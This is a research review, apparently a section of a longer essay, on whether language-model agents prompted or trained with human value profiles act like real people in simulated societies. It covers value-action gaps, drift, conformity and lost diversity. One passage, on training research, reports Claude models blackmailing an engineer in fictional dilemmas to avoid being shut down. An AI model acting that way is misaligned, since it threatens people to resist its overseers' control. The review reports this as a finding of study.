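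The researchers sampled respondents from ten countries and turned each person's answers to the questions behind these two scales into a persona made of short descriptions. Twelve models then answered other WVS questions in character, and the researchers averaged the answers by country. In most combinations of model and country, the averages were closer to the real ones than when the prompt gave only a country, or details such as age and education. The gains were largest for countries poorly represented in training data, such as Ghana. Once the prompt described a person's values, adding their nationality made only a modest difference.

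The answers were still much too uniform. A common remedy is to flatten the model's probabilities, so that unlikely answers become more likely, but this also drags the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues added a factor that pulls it back:

new probability of answer *k* ∝ (old probability)^(1/*T*) × exp(*β* × value of answer *k*)

A larger *T* spreads the answers out, and adjusting *β* keeps their average unchanged. This calibration brought the spread much closer to that of human answers. The researchers set *T* for each question from human answers to the other questions. Someone testing a new norm would therefore need human data on comparable questions, and might have little reason to expect the same *T* to suit actions. Uniformity is a particular problem for norm tests because a few dissenters may decide whether a rule holds.

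Models also misrepresent some outlooks more than others. In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questionnaires on values and psychological needs as personas that varied in social position and personality. According to *Beyond Words*, a summary by the AI company Symanto, the 7,290 personas reproduced seven of the nine compatibilities between values that the researchers checked, but only seven of the twelve conflicts. The failures involved social transformation and minority worldviews, which the researchers connect with a bias towards mainstream opinion. The model also linked women and non-binary people too strongly with benevolence and universalism, while a persona's cultural background made almost no difference.

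Chulvi and colleagues did not assign values to these personas, so their results do not directly test value prompting. They are still relevant to norm tests, because researchers often add a gender or an age to a value profile, which may introduce the associated stereotype. The missing outlooks also matter, because people who want to overturn existing arrangements, or who are poorly suited to the majority's customs, are often the ones who object to a new norm. A simulation that underrepresents them will make the norm look more acceptable than it is.

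### Could the circle come from the meaning of the words?

Even the "behaviour" in these studies consists of questionnaire answers. One questionnaire asks how often the respondent did something in the past year, but a model has no past year to report on, and it has no money to lose in the charity game. Yehudai and colleagues can fairly reply that most of the human data are also self-reports, so the two are comparable, and that they make no claims about what happens inside a model. This defends the study as a simulation of questionnaires, but it gives less support to a simulated society, where residents have to act. The systematic review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models often express different values on questionnaires than in open-ended conversation.

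The PVQ is probably also in the models' training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires and found that the PVQ was one of the two most familiar. When the researchers blanked out an item's key word, the models supplied it 57 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 88 percent of the time. The models matched items to values with an average accuracy score of 0.91, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. When told to produce a particular score on an item, they missed by an average of 0.35 points on the six-point scale, compared with 2.17 for random answers.

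Much of this can be done without remembering the test, because anyone who reads English can see that a wish to be rich belongs under power and that "very much like me" earns the highest score. When the models were given only an item's number and had to write out the item, their versions were no closer to the original than a short definition of the value was (an average similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.41 for the definition). Qwen3-235B had the best agreement on behaviour in Yehudai and colleagues' main results, but it supplied only 30 percent of the missing words, and all but one of the other models that Han, Song and colleagues tested supplied more. Memorised items are therefore unlikely to explain Qwen3-235B's success.

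Other evidence also counts against simple recall. Chulvi and colleagues' personas stayed consistent on a newly developed scale that GPT-4o could not have seen. Rozen and colleagues took their anchors from a different questionnaire and named only one value at a time, so the model had to work out the other 18. Yehudai and colleagues got the full pattern of conflicts only when they added a description to the name of a value, though the name alone should have been enough if the models were reciting Schwartz's theory.

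A model that has never seen the PVQ may still produce the circle from the meanings of the words. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested this without using personas or collecting answers. They fed the text of the 57 items to models that turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The items are phrased so similarly that their raw embeddings all looked alike, so the researchers subtracted the average embedding from each one. This removed the shared phrasing and allowed opposite items to have negative correlations.

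The resulting similarities between the 19 values correlated at 0.74 with the human ones. Multidimensional scaling again arranged the values in a circle. After alignment, this map agreed with the human one at 0.88 along one axis and 0.82 along the other, which is very roughly 0.7 on Yehudai and colleagues' scale. Yehudai and colleagues' value-prompted populations scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a different version of the questionnaire, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that a system can get most of a good score without simulating anyone. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that their models' training data may have included the questionnaire, but they doubt that this matters much, because they gave the models no information about the aim of recovering a value structure.

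Han, Lim and colleagues found that the shared value directions inside a chat model form a rough circle, with two dimensions capturing 72.5 percent of the variation. This is also consistent with an explanation based on word meaning.

The people who build value-prompted agents can reasonably answer that meaning and motivation are compatible explanations. The words for opposing goals may be opposed because people who pursue one goal tend to give up the other. Pellert and colleagues likewise think that embeddings and human ratings draw on a shared structure of meaning. A model that has learned this structure from human writing might use it to infer correctly how a power-seeking person would treat a hungry neighbour, which is all a simulation needs.

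The inference is most doubtful where people don't behave as the words for their values suggest. In the Polish study of everyday acts, benevolence was unrelated to giving to charity, and in the survey of 78 countries, self-focused people tended to help more, though the words suggest the opposite in both cases. The low agreement on prosocialness may be another such case, since the meaning of its items is plain and the models still failed to match the human pattern. An agent that got such cases right without having seen the data would be much stronger evidence for value prompting than another set of answers that reproduces the circular structure of values.

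## Do a single agent's choices follow its assigned values?

Suppose a researcher tells a resident of the factory community to value power. In an interview before work, the resident says it cares most about status. That evening, it gives a unit of resources to its hungry neighbour. Has the simulation gone wrong?

Whether the gift counts as a mismatch depends on what we compare it with. It contradicts what the resident said about itself, and it fits badly with the assigned value. But self-focused people in the survey of 78 countries tended to help more, so a power-minded person might well have done the same. The comparisons can also have different results in other cases. A resident with a power profile may talk warmly about kindness and give freely, so that its actions match its words but not its profile. Another may hoard every day, as it said it would and as its profile suggests, and still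 not behave much like a real person. The term "value-action gap" strictly covers only mismatches between stated values and actions, though researchers use it more loosely.

### Do models choose as they say?

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared what models say with what they choose. They crossed 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 scenarios, and took 56 specific values from Schwartz's work, including social power, loyalty and choosing one's own goals. For each pairing of scenario and value, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, 14,784 actions in all.

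Seven models then rated how far they agreed with a value in a given scenario and, in a separate task, picked one of the two actions. The researchers used eight wordings of each task and averaged the results. In one mismatch, in a scenario about work in India, the model rejected social power but then chose to make decisions for a team and hold everyone to its timelines.

The main measure, the alignment rate, is an F1 score for the rarer answer, "disagree":

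alignment rate = 2 × *B* / (2 × *B* + mismatches)

Here *B* is the number of cases in which the model both rejects the value and picks the action that rejects it. The formula leaves out cases in which the model accepts the value both times. Random choices would score about 0.3. GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 0.18, with most of its rates below 0.25. GPT-4o-mini did best, averaging 0.56. The paper's text gives its highest rate as 0.653, but a table lists 0.67 for the United States.

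These rates understate the models' consistency. Every model had mismatches in 14 to 19 percent of all cases, with GPT-3.5-turbo at 19 percent and GPT-4o-mini at 15 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo scored so low because nearly all its mismatches went the same way. It rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it 1,385 times, and did the reverse only 36 times. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite tendency, endorsing a value and then choosing against it 903 times and doing the reverse 203 times. Interviews with residents could therefore understate or overstate how far they act on a value, depending on the model that runs them.

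Some of the mismatches may be labelling errors. Many managers, for example, set deadlines without valuing dominance. Shen and colleagues had people from the relevant cultures check 90 of the actions and explanations. These reviewers judged 88 percent of the actions correct, so the error rate in the labels may not be far below the mismatch rate. The "actions" are also short written self-descriptions, so choosing one is more like answering a second questionnaire than giving up a unit of food.

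### How large is the gap in people?

A mismatch rate of 15 percent is hard to interpret without a comparable rate for people, who also don't always do what they say. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, criticise Shen and colleagues for omitting this human baseline. Their own study includes one, but it concerns beliefs about a situation rather than values.

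The human data came from an experiment in which 929 American adults played robbers choosing between two beaches with treasure. A queen had installed new security at one or both beaches, and her announcement about it might be false. Participants estimated the chance that the security was at the first beach, the second or both, then robbed one beach or called off the robbery. Wang, Hunt and colleagues counted a gap whenever someone robbed the beach they had thought most likely to be secure.

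People chose the place where they expected to be caught 24.7 percent of the time. GPT-4.1, playing each participant from a list of demographic details, did so almost every time. It also never called off the robbery, and it gave only 19 different sets of beliefs in 929 runs, compared with 340 among the people. A simulated community of such agents could make any penalty look useless, because the agents choose to go where they expect to be caught.

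Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on a small amount of human data changed its behaviour substantially. The experiment had eight groups, each with a different combination of announcement and treasure values. Fine-tuning on data from a quarter of one group, about 30 people, cut the gap by more than half. Using a quarter of every group brought the gap to 23.8 or 24.4 percent, depending on how the researchers sampled participants.

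So a gap of zero is the wrong target for a simulated person. But an agent can contradict itself as often as people do for different reasons. Wang, Hunt and colleagues reran the original study's statistical analysis on the simulated data. In people, 13 of the 22 estimated relations were statistically significant. The best fine-tuned model reproduced 10 of the 13 with the right sign, but it also produced significant results for a third of the relations that were not significant in people. The two models closest to the human gap reproduced only seven and nine of the 13. These relations matter more than the overall rate in a norm test, because whether a penalty deters anyone depends on how choices shift as the perceived risk rises.

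### Beliefs and behaviour in the Trust Game

In the Trust Game, a standard economics experiment, one player, the trustor, receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 play the trustor in character, and compared their choices with what the same models had predicted.

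For the population-level comparison, the researchers asked each model how traits such as age, education or openness would affect the amount sent. The model ranked the age groups, for instance, from most to least generous. It then played 50 personas, and the researchers ranked the same groups by how much the personas sent. The median correlation between the two rankings across nine traits ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the researchers asked the question. Explaining the game before asking for predictions did not improve the correlations. These correlations are rough, because a trait with only two levels, such as being a US citizen or not, can only give a correlation of 1 or −1.

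When the models predicted dollar amounts, they greatly overestimated how much personality matters. In all three models, the predicted share of the variation in giving explained by openness differed from the share in actual play by more than 50 percentage points.

Mannekote and colleagues also told the models which ranking to act on, which is closer to assigning a value. When each model was told to follow its own earlier ranking, agreement between ranking and actions rose from 0.50 to 0.80 in the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 in the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to zero in Gemma. The researchers then altered the rankings slightly, so that they still correlated at 0.8 with the originals. Agreement with the altered rankings was only 0.30 in the larger Llama, 0.08 in Gemma and −0.14 in the smaller Llama. The Llama models apparently followed an instruction well only when it matched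 their own earlier ranking. If values work the same way, an instruction to prize power will have less effect on a model that tends to favour universalism, but this experiment tested beliefs about groups of people and did not assign values.

Each model played one persona for six rounds against a partner who returned the same amount every round ($1, $3 or $5), and forecast its own transfers. The forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they reached, except for the smaller Llama's with the partners who returned $3 or $5. Asking an agent what it will do is therefore a poor substitute for running the simulation, even when the partner is completely predictable.

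### Can an observer tell which values an agent was given?

If an agent acts on its assigned values, an observer who hasn't been told those values should be able to infer them from its behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bridging Values and Behavior* with ValuePlanner, an agent that lives alone in a simulated home. Its value profile is a list of weights on seven values. A language model proposes goals that should fit those weights, such as a tidy room, and a second prompt is used to criticise the proposal. A conventional planning program then works out the steps to reach the goals.

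The researchers showed people 16 records of the agent's actions, each produced under a particular profile, and asked them to rank the seven values behind those actions. They collected three rankings per record, which were clearly more accurate than random orderings. Physical needs could still take priority over the profile. An agent that prized achievement slept first when it started out exhausted, then pursued its ambitions.

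This may not be due to the elaborate design. A language model also inferred the rankings for ValuePlanner and four simpler agents. Its rankings agreed with the assigned ones at 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.81 for an agent that only reasoned one step at a time. Apparently any of these models can match household activities to values. ValuePlanner's advantage was that it took about 16 kinds of action per run, compared with 7 to 11 for the others.

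Little of this carries over to a community where an agent may have to give something up to help a hungry neighbour. Because its agent is alone, ValuePlanner leaves out power, tradition and universalism, and merges benevolence and conformity into a value called stewardship. Stewardship mostly means looking after the house, which doesn't require the agent to give up anything for others.

It is also unclear how easily an observer should be able to guess an agent's values from its actions. The values of an agent that cleans all day are easy to guess, but few people behave that way. In the Polish study of everyday acts, most correlations between people's values and single acts were weak, so a short record of a real person's day would probably reveal little about their priorities. The ValuePlanner study did not test how well real people's values could be guessed from comparable records, so good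 guesses about an agent show that it follows its profile, but not whether it follows it too closely.

### One model, different values

The same model can also show different values when it answers questions and when it carries out tasks. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to do with software tools, and found very different value profiles in the two formats. The full benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 small software environments. Each task puts two values in conflict without saying so, and a model judge scores all of the agent's actions for signs of either value. Psychologists checked the tasks and the scoring rules.

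With no assigned profile, the 14 models in the main experiment behaved fairly similarly. Of the values the PVQ measures, security, self-direction and universalism scored highest, and benevolence scored near the bottom. The low benevolence might surprise a researcher who knew a model only as a friendly chatbot, and it could reduce helping in a simulated community before anyone assigned a value.

The values also changed with the harness, the program around the model that feeds it information, gives it tools and carries out its actions. When Dong and colleagues moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 from a bare harness to one called OpenClaw, conformity rose from seventh to second among its values. The same change of harness could shift two models' values in opposite directions. In a simulated society, the harness includes the code that summarises each resident's day and stores its memories. Rewriting that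 code may therefore alter the residents' values even if the prompts that assign them stay the same.

Dong and colleagues then assigned values to three models. They used five moral values (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) instead of Schwartz's ten, and told the models to follow an order as different as possible from the one they naturally showed. With an ordinary prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five values ended up at exactly the assigned rank, compared with the one expected from a random order. The prompts had some effect, such as raising care from fifth to second place in GPT-5.4, but the resulting order was still far from the assigned one.

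Instructions built into the harness as a "skill", a package the agent uses while it works, did much better than prompts, putting 3.7 of the five values at the right rank on average. GPT-5.4 reproduced the entire order in one harness. The comparison is somewhat biased toward skills, because it uses the best of several harnesses for each model with skills, while the prompted agents all ran in the bare harness. Even so, a value prompt that works on a questionnaire may barely change how an agent ranks its priorities when it has a job to do.

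### Why reasoning about a value can produce a caricature

There is little evidence on whether agents behave like people with the same values, because it requires records of real behaviour. In Context-Value-Action, Zhang, Sun and colleagues used such records from Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare. They held back a tenth of the users, simulated them with several kinds of agent, and compared the spread of values in the simulated population with the spread among the real users. The table also gives the share of Yelp ratings and Foursquare locations that each kind of agent predicted correctly.

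| Agent | Variety of values, compared with real users | Ratings correct | Locations correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no extra reasoning rounds | +7% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Prompted, two rounds | −35% | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Prompted, four rounds | −41% | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Trained on real behaviour | +19% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| The same, with preference training | +28% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| The same, with the trained verifier | +1% | 0.47 | 0.32 |

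Asking the prompted agents to reason more about the psychology of the person they were playing reduced the variety among them by over a third and moved the averages towards the ends of the scale. It also made their predictions of individual ratings more accurate, so a researcher who checked only accuracy would have taken the extra reasoning for an improvement and missed the population's loss of unusual members.

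Zhang, Sun and colleagues attribute the loss to a model's biases, which reduce a person's real values to an archetype that further reasoning then builds on. GPT-4o's explanation for sending the tired computer professional to the gym shows how this can happen. The character admits to being tired and foggy, "but that's exactly why I grab my gym bag". Fatigue would keep many people at home, but here it becomes another reason for the character to act in a self-directed way.

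Simple arithmetic shows how self-checking can make this worse. Say that people who love novelty choose the adventurous option on 60 percent of evenings, and that a model proposes it equally often. If the model drafts two plans and keeps the one that better expresses a love of novelty, it goes for adventure unless both drafts are dull:

1 − 0.4² = 0.84

With four drafts, the figure is 97 percent. Each draft was realistic, and the exaggeration comes entirely from choosing the most typical one. A population moves towards a single type if the model is also biased towards one value and its reasoning shifts every agent towards it.

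The trained verifier also chooses among drafts, but its scoring was trained on what real people did in similar situations, so it can choose a draft about a quiet evening. This probably explains why the spread of values came so close to the real one. However, the prompted agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the trained ones on Qwen2.5-7B, so part of the difference between them may come from the underlying model (this doesn't affect the comparison between more and fewer rounds of reasoning). The tool that inferred everyone's values from text may also understate their variety when the wording is uniform. The best agent still got more than half of the ratings wrong, so many members of a society of such agents might behave unlike the people they represent, even if the society's overall mix of values is about right.

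Caricature is hard to notice when the judge is another language model. Zhang, Sun and colleagues point out that a judge with similar training may accept a wildly aggressive reply as an excellent portrayal of an irritable person. ValuePlanner could have this problem because a language model scored it. Its score for serving its assigned values rose from 12.4 to 17.1 with four rounds of criticism. People who compared pairs of records broadly agreed with that model about which one served the values better, but they did not judge which looked more like a person's day.

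### Do trained-in values carry over better?

If prompts have a weak or exaggerated effect on action, training might do better. Some of the best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which looked for training that would stop Anthropic's Claude models from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The problem is similar because it also depends on whether a value learned in one setting will guide action in another, although the models were not assigned Schwartz's values.

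The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very like those in the test. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

The most effective training data was conversations in which the assistant helps a user think through an ethical dilemma without acting itself. A small set of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as a set of near-copies of the test that was 28 times as large. The model trained on them also did better on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on near-copies had improved the test score without improving behaviour in such audits.

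Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem to Claude's earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary conversation. That had been enough for a chatbot but did not carry over to situations where the model could use tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations helped, even though the tools were of no use for the request. This is consistent with Dong and colleagues' finding that a model shows different values when acting as an agent than when answering questions.

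Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct seems to have depended partly on the character being called Claude. A model trained to be benevolent might likewise become less benevolent when a prompt has it play someone else, such as Maria, who works at the second factory.

The success reported in *Teaching Claude Why* may not be typical. Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes a resident's stated reason for sharing its food weaker evidence of why it shared, so researchers who want to know whether it acts on benevolence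 will have to vary the situation and watch what it does.

None of these studies assigns one model the same Schwartz profile by both prompting and training, and then compares its choices with those of people who have that profile. The robbery experiment comes closest. In it, a few dozen human examples improved the realism of the choices far more than a description of the person did. But nobody yet has examples of how people behave under a new norm, so training would have to use behaviour under older rules and rely on the model to generalise.

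## Do assigned values last when agents talk to one another?

Agents in a simulated society talk to one another, and each conversation can become part of the model's input for its next reply. An agent that values tradition at the start might sound quite different after a week of arguments. Researchers therefore measure both value faithfulness, the degree to which an agent expresses its assigned values when the simulation begins, and value drift, any later change in the values it expresses.

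With older models, even small talk disturbed the assigned values. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) had 21 models play either 60 Tolkien characters or 50 real people. Each model chatted briefly in character about an unrelated topic, such as chess, grammar or a joke, then answered the PVQ. The researchers ranked the characters on every value after each topic and correlated the rankings between topics. If Gandalf values tradition more than Frodo after a chat about chess, he should still do so after a joke. The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached a correlation of only 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Longer conversations made the rankings less stable.

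When the same model had no assigned character, the order of its ten values correlated at 0.84 across topics. The measure for assigned characters isn't strictly comparable, because it ranks characters rather than values. Still, the model's default values seem to have been more stable than the characters it played.

### Faithfulness and drift in 3,895 conversations

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, followed agents through longer discussions of questions that divide people with different values. They built 1,238 agents from World Values Survey respondents and simulated 3,895 conversations on 15 topics, about six per agent. They compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Gemma-4-E4B.

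The profiles used the two Inglehart–Welzel scales, traditional to secular-rational and survival to self-expression, instead of Schwartz's ten values. The researchers used ten of a respondent's survey answers to place the agent at either end or in the middle of each scale, giving nine possible combinations. The prompt also contained a short biography and one of four communication styles, chosen at random.

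Pairs of agents from different cultural backgrounds then discussed a claim, such as that farmers in dry regions need limits on water use. Before each reply, an agent had to guess its partner's values, assess the partner's argument and consider whether to revise its own values. A summary of each conversation went into the agent's memory.

A model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read the conversations and rated each agent on both scales, using five points for each. On one scale, the points were strongly traditional, leaning traditional, balanced, leaning secular-rational and strongly secular-rational. The judge's rating of the first two conversations measured faithfulness, and comparing that rating with its rating of the whole history measured drift. Under the strict criterion, an agent with a traditional profile counts as faithful only if the judge labels it strongly or leaning traditional. The lenient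 criterion also accepts "balanced".

| Model | Faithful (strict) | Faithful (lenient) | Drifted (strict) | Drifted (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

By the strict criterion, more than half of the agents failed to express their profile from the outset, and few changed afterwards.

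### What happened to the moderates

Both criteria are defined for agents at one end of a scale, and Atif and colleagues don't explain how they scored agents assigned to the middle. About 20 percent of the profiles were balanced on both scales, and at least another 21 percent were traditional on one scale and balanced on the other. If all these agents failed the strict test, no model could have scored above 59 percent, and a score of 44 percent would look much better.

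A smaller follow-up test makes it unlikely that balanced profiles always failed. The test covered the nine combinations roughly evenly, and five of them include a balanced position. If those five had always failed, fewer than half of the agents could have passed, but GPT-4o scored 71 percent. Some agents with a balanced position must therefore have counted as faithful, presumably because the judge also labelled them balanced.

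The share of moderate agents, those balanced on both scales, still fell. They made up 19.8 percent of the assigned profiles, but by the end the judge put only 13.0 percent of the GPT-4o agents, 7.7 percent of the Gemini agents and 6.6 percent of the Gemma agents in that group. The group that combined traditional and survival values grew from 10.3 percent to 18.4, 37.2 and 39.2 percent, respectively. Most of the agents who joined it had started with traditional values and a balanced position between survival and self-expression.

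The topics may explain part of this shift. Many, such as unemployment benefits, the retirement age and fair prices for crops, concern people's livelihoods. The judge's instructions define survival values in terms of economic and physical security, so a moderate person who worries aloud about a pension could easily get that label. Nobody had real people with the same profiles discuss the same topics, so we can't tell how much of the shift is specific to the models.

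The judge is another source of uncertainty. On a sample of 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It agreed much more with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). GPT-5.2, the other model considered as a judge, scored only 0.10, so a different judge might have produced quite different percentages. Atif and colleagues treat the figures as approximate and put more weight on the contrast between frequent failure at the start and little change later.

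### Persuasion and biography

A persuasive communication style was the strongest and most consistent predictor of unfaithfulness in all three models. It multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by about 3.3 in Gemini and Gemma and by 5.0 in GPT-4o, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 83 percent. Atif and colleagues suspect that instructing a model to persuade brings out generic habits of argument from its training, which then compete with the assigned profile.

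Persuasiveness may not be what made these agents less faithful to their assigned values, because they were also unreceptive to other views. In GPT-4o and Gemini, agents low in both persuasiveness and receptiveness were less faithful too. Unreceptive agents were told to demand evidence and logical consistency, which could make a traditional person sound secular-rational. Whichever instruction is responsible, the result complicates simulations of norms, because residents who argue about a proposed rule will often be trying to persuade one another.

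In the follow-up test, the researchers removed the biographies and kept only the assigned values. Strict faithfulness rose to 71 percent in GPT-4o, 68.3 percent in Gemini and 39 percent in Gemma. Drift also rose slightly, to between 3.7 and 8.5 percent. The biographies may have brought in stereotypes that competed with the assigned values.

The two sets of scores are hard to compare, though, because the mix of agents was different. The follow-up used only 82 agents, spread over the nine combinations, while the full sample reflected the survey and so contained many more moderates. Agents at either end of a scale were more likely to be faithful than those in the middle, so the new mix alone would probably have raised the scores. With 82 agents, the 71 percent figure also has a margin of error of about ten points. Comparing the same 82 agents with and without their biographies would be a better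 test.

### Why low drift is weak comfort

Drift is measured from the values an agent first expressed, which may not be the ones in its profile. If an agent has a self-expression profile but talks only about security in all six conversations, it counts as unfaithful throughout but not as having drifted. Out of every 1,000 GPT-4o agents, about 558 begin with the wrong values by the strict criterion and about 19 change later. A researcher who compared the society's first week with its last would therefore see a stable population and could miss that many of its agents had the wrong values from the start.

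The design of the experiment also favours stability. The prompt for every reply repeated the agent's profile and described values as "deeply ingrained" and slow to change. The judge rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single answer, although those two conversations made up about a third of an average agent's history. An agent that changed its outlook in its last conversation might therefore keep the same overall label. Showing a judge the first two and last two conversations separately, without saying which came first, would probably reveal more drift.

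These choices may help explain why Kovač and colleagues found much less stability. They used older models and measured ten values on a questionnaire. Small changes can alter the ranking of those values, but broad labels such as "traditional" would hide them.

Some stability is realistic, since people's values also change slowly. But six short discussions don't correspond to any particular period of a person's life, so it isn't obvious how much the agents' values should have drifted.

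### Do agents agree too easily?

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents directly with people, but on opinions, which change more readily than values. The researchers collected discussions from 2,788 people in the United States, in 697 groups of four. Each group discussed one contentious statement, such as "Euthanasia can be justified." Participants privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale, exchanged short posts and chatted with each of the other three in turn, then rated the statement again. The researchers gave language-model agents the participants' demographic details, initial opinions and reasons, and simulated the discussions.

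Talking brought people's private opinions only slightly closer together. The standard deviation of opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points on average among people, and by 0.34 among agents run by Llama-3.1-8B. Both people and agents tended to move towards their partner's position, but the agents moved further than the people did. One participant distrusted the mainstream news media because billionaires own them, and still did at the end. The simulated version of this participant announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

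Fine-tuning the model on human discussions reduced the fall to 0.06, slightly less than the fall in people. It also reduced excessive agreement in two other small models. Some errors remained in how individual agents changed their minds, so a realistic amount of agreement in a group doesn't guarantee that the right members changed theirs.

These results suggest that an untrained society would reach a consensus about a new rule faster than people would. They don't show that values would converge in the same way, because a resident can accept the sharing rule and still value power.

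### How one agent's values affect the rest

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, traced influence between agents by changing the values of some and measuring how others responded. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's older survey. A language model rated how strongly the answers endorsed each value on a scale from 0 to 10.

In the basic experiment, an agent reads the answers of five others before giving its own. Some of the five have instructions to embrace or reject the value completely. By varying how many do, the researchers can fit a straight line:

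agent's score = *β* × average score of the others + constant

The slope *β* measures an agent's susceptibility to the other agents. With a *β* of 0.6, a five-point rise in the others' average raises the agent's own score by three points. The mean *β* over all 56 values was 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. Changing the model used to simulate a society could therefore nearly double the agents' influence on one another.

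Some values were much easier to shift than others. In Qwen3-8B, self-transcendence values were the hardest group to shift, with an average *β* of 0.45, while the other three higher-order groups were all close to 0.61. Tradition was especially easy to shift, at 0.68. Other agents had more influence when they came from varied backgrounds than when they shared a background, even though their average view was about the same.

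Confident phrasing alone has some effect. In a control experiment on ten of the values, the other agents spoke assertively but had no instructions about the value. The target's score varied by about 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when the others argued for or against the value, so most of the effect came from their arguments. The measurements are also more reliable here than in the conversation study. The judge's scores correlated at 0.83 with human ratings of 224 answers, probably because scoring one short answer is easier than inferring a worldview from several conversations.

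Susceptibility also affects how long a disturbance lasts. Suppose everyone in the first round shifts by the same amount, and everyone in each later round reads all the answers from the round before. After *n* further rounds, the remaining fraction of the shift is roughly:

remaining fraction = *β*ⁿ

After three rounds, a value with a *β* of 0.98 keeps 94 percent of the shift, one with 0.59 keeps 21 percent, and one with 0.28 keeps 2 percent. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated values at these three levels. The most susceptible value stayed disturbed for many rounds, and the least susceptible recovered almost at once.

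When the researchers altered only one agent, its effect depended on its position in the network. An agent whose answers reached much of the group had a large effect. The effect was smaller if the agent also read many answers from unaltered agents, which weakened the influence of its instructions.

In a more practical task, three agents wrote an opinion piece together: one planned it, the second drafted it and the third polished it. Only the planner had instructions to hold a value, either national security or detachment from worldly concerns. A separate model rated how strongly the finished pieces endorsed the value, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages were 7.0 for national security and 6.9 for detachment, compared with 4.0 and 3.0 when the planner had no such instructions. The other two agents kept to an outline that already contained the value. If one resident drafts a community's rules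 and others only edit them, the first resident's values might survive in the same way.

The agents whose responses Liu and colleagues measured had no assigned value profiles, and their prompt told them to examine the other agents' answers and then update their own. An agent firmly instructed to prize benevolence might be harder to sway, but testing this would require repeating the experiment with assigned profiles.

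### Less variety than in human societies

A society can also lose its range of values even if each member resembles the people it represents reasonably well. In June 2026, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, tested 18 models on 19 national cultures by comparing agents with one another. Their main society had five agents, from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand, all run by the same model. The agents answered 223 World Values Survey questions in line with what is typical of their culture. The distance between two agents is:

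distance = 100 × √(sum of squared differences between answers) / √(sum of squared largest possible differences)

The distance between two agents ranges from 0, when their answers are identical, to 100, when they choose opposite extremes on every question. The society's value diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents.

The human diversity score for the five countries was 44.07. The most diverse society, run by Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 36.12. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, lower than two older models from the same company. Even these scores contain some noise, since five agents who were all assigned to be Chinese still differed from one another by between 4.6 and 15.2 points, depending on the model.

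Diversity had almost no correlation with how closely the agents matched their own countries (−0.12), so checking each agent separately wouldn't reveal the shortfall in diversity. Running different agents on different models helped a little. Xu and colleagues evaluated all 1.9 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five countries, and the best was only 1.65 points more diverse than the best single-model society. In the three recent models they examined further, the shortfall grew as they added countries.

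The human figure is somewhat crude because it represents each country by its most common answer to each question. If 51 percent of people say yes in one country and 49 percent do in another, the two countries count as opposites on that question, even though their people answered almost identically. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction fits the earlier comparison of 106 models with survey respondents, in which the models also varied too little.

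Next, Xu and colleagues let agents in six of the societies see one another's answers, labelled by culture, before answering again. The agents became more alike, although psychological research on group identity suggests that contact with outsiders can make people emphasise what sets their own group apart. Diversity fell in every society, by 1.27 points on average, and none returned to its starting level within five rounds. This loss is small compared with the initial gap of about eight points or more, so most of the shortfall in diversity existed before the agents interacted. Reading a list of answers is also a much weaker form of contact than an argument.

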